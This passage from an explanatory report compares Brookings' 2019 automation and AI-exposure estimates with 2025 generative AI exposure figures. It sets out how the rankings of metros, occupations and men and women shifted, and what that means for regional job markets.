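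Claims data could also miss much of the harm to exposed workers. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment nationwide has risen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young people. People in those occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, though they aren't losing jobs any faster. Someone out of work for eight months instead of four still files only one new claim, and a graduate looking for a first job usually can't file at all. California's flat statewide total therefore doesn't rule out a harder job market for exposed workers.

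No comparable figures show whether that search has lengthened more in San Jose or Washington than in Toledo. No one has broken Kaymak's result down by metro area, so the evidence that the most exposed places are doing worse comes mainly from the Bay Area and Seattle, where the effects of AI are hard to separate from those of a slump in tech.

### Who stands to gain and lose

Brookings expects the most exposed metros both to gain the most from generative AI and to be hurt the most by displacement. Muro told Route Fifty, a news site for state and local government, that both can happen in the same place (*‘Not your parents’ automation’*, 2025). A San Jose software company might sell more with the same staff while the insurance office next door lays off its clerks. Muro also thought big coastal cities would have more money to help people who lose work.

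The Brookings figures are consistent with either heavy job turnover or a boom in the most exposed metro areas. The Stanford economist Nicholas Bloom, who was not involved in the research, told Bloomberg's *The Forecast* (2025) that the outcome depends on whether AI substitutes for workers or complements them. If it substitutes for them, he expects heavy job turnover and possibly job losses in the Bay Area and the cities from Washington to Boston. He compared that outcome to the "China shock", when a surge of Chinese imports wiped out factory jobs in many American towns. If AI complements workers, the same areas could boom, because employers may hire more programmers if each one gets more done.

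The researchers worry that less exposed places will miss the gains. Muro told Route Fifty that AI could make the most prosperous parts of the country even more productive and so widen the regional divide. The Microsoft figures lend some support to that worry but suggest a different cause. Rural areas have nearly as much work that AI could speed up as cities do, but people there use it much less. If rural areas fall behind, slow internet connections, an older population or distrust of the technology may matter more than the mix of jobs.

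The small gap in exposure also makes it hard to accept the argument's other claim, that these places will be largely insulated from the risks. An average score of 30% still leaves them exposed, and some smaller places have more than their share of the clerical workers who would find it hardest to recover from losing a job.

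## How the pattern differs from earlier automation

In February 2025, Brookings called the geography of AI exposure "exactly opposite" to that of earlier automation. San Jose fits that description, since it was near the bottom of Brookings' automation ranking in 2019 and is at the top of its generative AI figures. But the claim doesn't fit clerical workers, who were highly exposed both times, or New York, where computers had already put heavy pressure on office jobs before 2019.

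### What machines could take over

Almost four years before ChatGPT, *Automation and Artificial Intelligence* (Muro, Maxim and Whiton, January 2019) estimated how much American work machines could do. It used ratings from the McKinsey Global Institute, a consulting firm's research arm. For each of about 800 occupations, the institute had estimated the share of current tasks that machines could take over with technology that already worked in demonstrations. The share was 100% for people who run packaging machines, 47% for retail salespeople and 4% for management analysts.

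The average was 46%. About a quarter of jobs (36 million) were in occupations where machines could take over more than 70% of the tasks, which Muro and his co-authors count as high risk. They call that threshold "mostly arbitrary", and their own tests suggested that one between 75% and 85% would be more realistic.

Occupations that don't require a bachelor's degree averaged 55%, and those that do averaged 24%. Workers aged 16 to 24 averaged 49%, largely because so many of them prepare and serve food. The average was 47% for Hispanic workers, 44% for Black workers, 40% for White workers and 39% for Asian workers. Rural areas were at about 50% and metro areas with fewer than 250,000 people at 48%. Kokomo, Indiana, a small industrial metro, was at almost 55%.

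Industrial robots and conventional software follow steps that someone has spelled out in advance, so they are good at routine tasks, such as repeating a weld or calculating a payroll, and poor at tasks with no fixed procedure. Managers and analysts mostly gained from them, because a computer that handles the calculations leaves more time for decisions. A language model doesn't need a written procedure, because it learns patterns from huge amounts of text. It can draft a report, analyze a contract or write code. Kinder and colleagues point out that only a few years earlier, experts had considered such work impossible for computers. A language model still can't do physical work such as cooking a meal or fitting a pipe.

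### Matching jobs to patents

Ten months later, Brookings published a very different picture. Muro, Whiton and Maxim (2019), in *What Jobs Are Affected by AI?*, replaced McKinsey's ratings with scores from Michael Webb, then a doctoral student at Stanford. Webb's idea was that patents show what a technology can do, so an occupation is exposed if its tasks resemble the wording of AI patents. The method has four steps:

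1. Webb selected 16,400 AI patents by looking for terms such as "neural network" in their titles and abstracts.
2. An algorithm extracted 8,000 pairs of a verb and its object, such as "diagnose disease", and counted how often they appear in patent titles.
3. It extracted the same kind of pair from the task descriptions in O*NET. A doctor's task of interpreting tests to diagnose a patient's condition gives "interpret, test" and "diagnose, condition".
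4. The more an occupation's pairs overlap with those in the patents, the higher its score, with extra weight for tasks that are frequent, important and relevant to the job.

A score of 0 is average, and a score of 1 is one standard deviation above average. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (Webb, 2019) applied the same method to robots and older software, and found that employment and wages fell in the occupations the method picked out. That is some reason to trust the method, although AI may not affect jobs in the same way.

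On Webb's AI exposure scores, workers with a bachelor's degree averaged 0.21, those with a graduate degree 0.15 and those with only a high school diploma 0.04. Exposure was highest around the 90th percentile of pay. Among the 100 largest metros, San Jose ranked first for exposure and Seattle fifth. Brookings had therefore linked AI to well-paid office work three years before ChatGPT, though the gap between workers with a bachelor's degree and those with only a high school diploma was less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

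McKinsey's ratings covered robots, ordinary software and AI together, while Webb's scores covered only AI and came from a different kind of evidence. Ten months of technical progress can't explain the difference between the two reports.

Factory towns stayed near the top in both rankings. Dalton, Georgia, was first among all metros in January and second in November, while Elkhart, Indiana, rose from third to first. Indiana and Kentucky were the two most exposed states each time. The biggest change was in places that depend on tourism. In May 2020, Brookings gave the example of Nevada, which fell from fifth among the states to second from last because AI patents have little in common with hotel and restaurant work.

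### How much has reversed

The table compares the two 2019 reports with the February 2025 figures. Ranks are among the 100 largest metros. For New York and Toledo, the table gives the brief's description instead of a percentage.

| Metro area | Tasks machines could take over (January 2019) | Webb's AI score (November 2019) | Generative AI exposure (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Jose | 40.4% (99th) | 0.20 (1st) | 43% |
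| Washington | 39.8% (100th) | 0.04 (18th) | 39% |
| San Francisco | 42.8% (94th) | 0.04 (22nd) | 39% |
| Seattle | 43.6% (87th) | 0.10 (5th) | 38% |
| New York | 42.2% (98th) | −0.05 (81st) | High |
| Toledo | 49.0% (1st) | 0.03 (32nd) | Low |
| Las Vegas | 48.2% (5th) | −0.16 (98th) | 31% |

The order of these cities largely reverses between the first and last columns of figures. Rural areas also went from above-average to below-average exposure, although the urban-rural gap in the 2025 figures is only five points. "Opposite" is a fair description of the extremes if the comparison is with the January 2019 report.

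Occupations show where the reversal stops.

| Occupation group | Tasks machines could take over (January 2019) | Webb's AI score (November 2019) | Generative AI exposure (October 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food preparation and serving | 81% | −0.92 | Fairly low |
| Production, including factory work | 79% | 0.84 | Low |
| Office and administrative support | 60% | −0.34 | High |
| Computing and mathematics | 37% | 1.04 | High |
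| Building and grounds cleaning | 21% | −0.45 | Fairly low |
| Architecture and engineering | 19% | 0.86 | High |
| Business and finance | 14% | 0.64 | High |

Factory work and food service went from high exposure to low, and finance and engineering went from low to high. But office support had the third-highest figure of 22 groups in January 2019 and is near the top again on OpenAI's ratings. Payroll clerks were at 87% in the older report. Cleaners were low then and still are. If the pattern had exactly reversed, clerks would now be less exposed than cleaners. The 2025 brief says that generative AI puts routine clerical and customer service tasks at risk, which is hard to reconcile with its last line.

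The percentages also measure different things. McKinsey assessed whether a machine could take over a task, while OpenAI's raters judged whether a model could halve the time it takes. A financial analyst whose judgment no machine can replace, but who spends half the day writing reports, could score low on McKinsey's measure and high on OpenAI's. This difference may explain some of the apparent reversal.

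### Cities in the computer era

The January 2019 estimates were a forecast to 2030 and beyond. The same report also examined the period from 1980 to 2016, when personal computers and industrial robots spread. The pattern in that period differs less from that of generative AI.

For this part, Muro and colleagues used a method from the economists David Autor and David Dorn. They classified 330 occupations by whether the work was mainly routine, then calculated the share of routine jobs in each local labor market in 1980. Detroit, with its car factories, had a share of 37.7%. New York, San Francisco and Washington also had high shares, all above 32%, mainly because they had many clerical jobs. Las Vegas had relatively little routine work.

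In those three big cities, the share of workers without a college education who were in low-paid service jobs rose by more than 12 percentage points by 2016, compared with around four in Las Vegas. In Brookings' *Countering the geographical impacts of automation*, Muro likewise groups New York's "millions of clerical workers" with Detroit's auto workers as people under special pressure from automation. Imports and offshoring affected many of the same jobs, so automation doesn't account for the whole shift.

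New York, San Francisco and Washington were therefore highly exposed in the computer era and are again now, while Las Vegas was less exposed both times. The people at risk are partly different, since these cities now have more programmers and analysts and fewer typists. Even so, the 2025 brief wrongly treats the January 2019 map as a guide to where earlier technology had done damage. Muro and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the big cities of the Northeast and West Coast would face less severe disruption than they had just been through.

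### Why the result for men and women changed

Men were more exposed in both 2019 reports. In the January report, machines could take over 42.6% of the tasks in the average man's job and 39.6% in the average woman's. Men held more than 70% of production jobs and more than 80% of transportation jobs, while women held most of the jobs in health care, education and personal services, where machines could take over a smaller share of tasks. The gap was small because women also held 70% of office support jobs, which raised their average.

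In November, men scored 0.22 on Webb's measure and women −0.06. Webb told Insurance Journal (2019) that the gap arose because women are more likely to work in jobs that need strong interpersonal skills. Clerical work also contributed, since office support scored below average this time. The most common verbs in the AI patents were "recognize", "predict", "detect", "identify", "determine", "control", "generate" and "classify". These verbs fit the work of a market researcher or a quality inspector better than the work of a secretary, who spends much of the day on letters and inquiries. Language models can write letters and answer inquiries, and in the 2024 ratings women were more exposed, at 36% against 25% for men.

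Webb's scores and OpenAI's ratings both measure exposure to AI, but they rank men and women in opposite order. Both the technology and the method changed between them, and the Brookings figures can't show how much each contributed to the difference. The method alone can produce odd results. Computer programmers scored 1.96 on Webb's measure and web developers −0.07, just below average, though people in both occupations write code. This is probably because O*NET describes the two jobs in different words. On OpenAI's ratings, computing as a whole is near the top.

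Huben Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) found that 20th-century technology consistently raised demand for occupations with more women, and for those with higher pay and education requirements. The decline of clerical work was an exception, and a large one for the women who did that work. These findings make the 2019 results less surprising, but they don't settle which sex technology usually favors.

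### How quickly the estimates date

The policy researcher Brent Orrell compared the January 2019 report with the 2025 brief soon after the latter came out. In *AI and American Dynamism*, Orrell (2025) concludes that expert estimates go out of date quickly, through no fault of the experts, because AI changes so fast. He also notes that Brookings had moved from writing about "risk" to writing about "exposure".

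Orrell is right about the speed, but doesn't mention the November 2019 report. Brookings had published two conflicting forecasts before ChatGPT existed, so the history looks less like ChatGPT overturning a single forecast. The later forecast was closer on graduates and tech centers but further off on clerical work. Even the January report had warned that AI might begin to put pressure on well-paid, non-routine jobs.

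The timing in the earlier forecasts is more clearly out of date. In the McKinsey projections cited in January 2019, adoption would pick up by about 2045 and be complete no earlier than 2065. Webb suggested, in a paper quoted by Insurance Journal, that the main effects on the labor market might not appear for three decades. By May 2026, Microsoft researchers estimated that about a third of working-age people in metropolitan counties were already using AI, at work or elsewhere.

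In January 2019 the Brookings researchers called their figures "prompts to discussion" and an upper bound on what automation would do. They thought the figures could still show which kinds of work and which places would change most, and so help governments decide where to offer training. The 2025 brief makes a similar case for measuring exposure and adds that policymakers need to keep tracking it because the pattern can change.

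That is a reasonable argument for using the estimates to decide where to look, but a weaker one for using them to choose a career. In 2019, Muro and colleagues suggested that young people could train for the occupations least open to automation, which included software developers, at 8%. Employment among young developers has since fallen sharply, whether or not AI is the main cause, and someone who chose the field in 2019 because it looked safe would have graduated just as generative AI arrived.

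The older ratings are still useful. They covered robots, checkout machines and warehouse systems, and generative AI doesn't make a factory worker in Toledo any safer from a robot. Places like Toledo are, at most, insulated from AI that works through a screen, and many still have the factory jobs that put them at the top of the January 2019 list.
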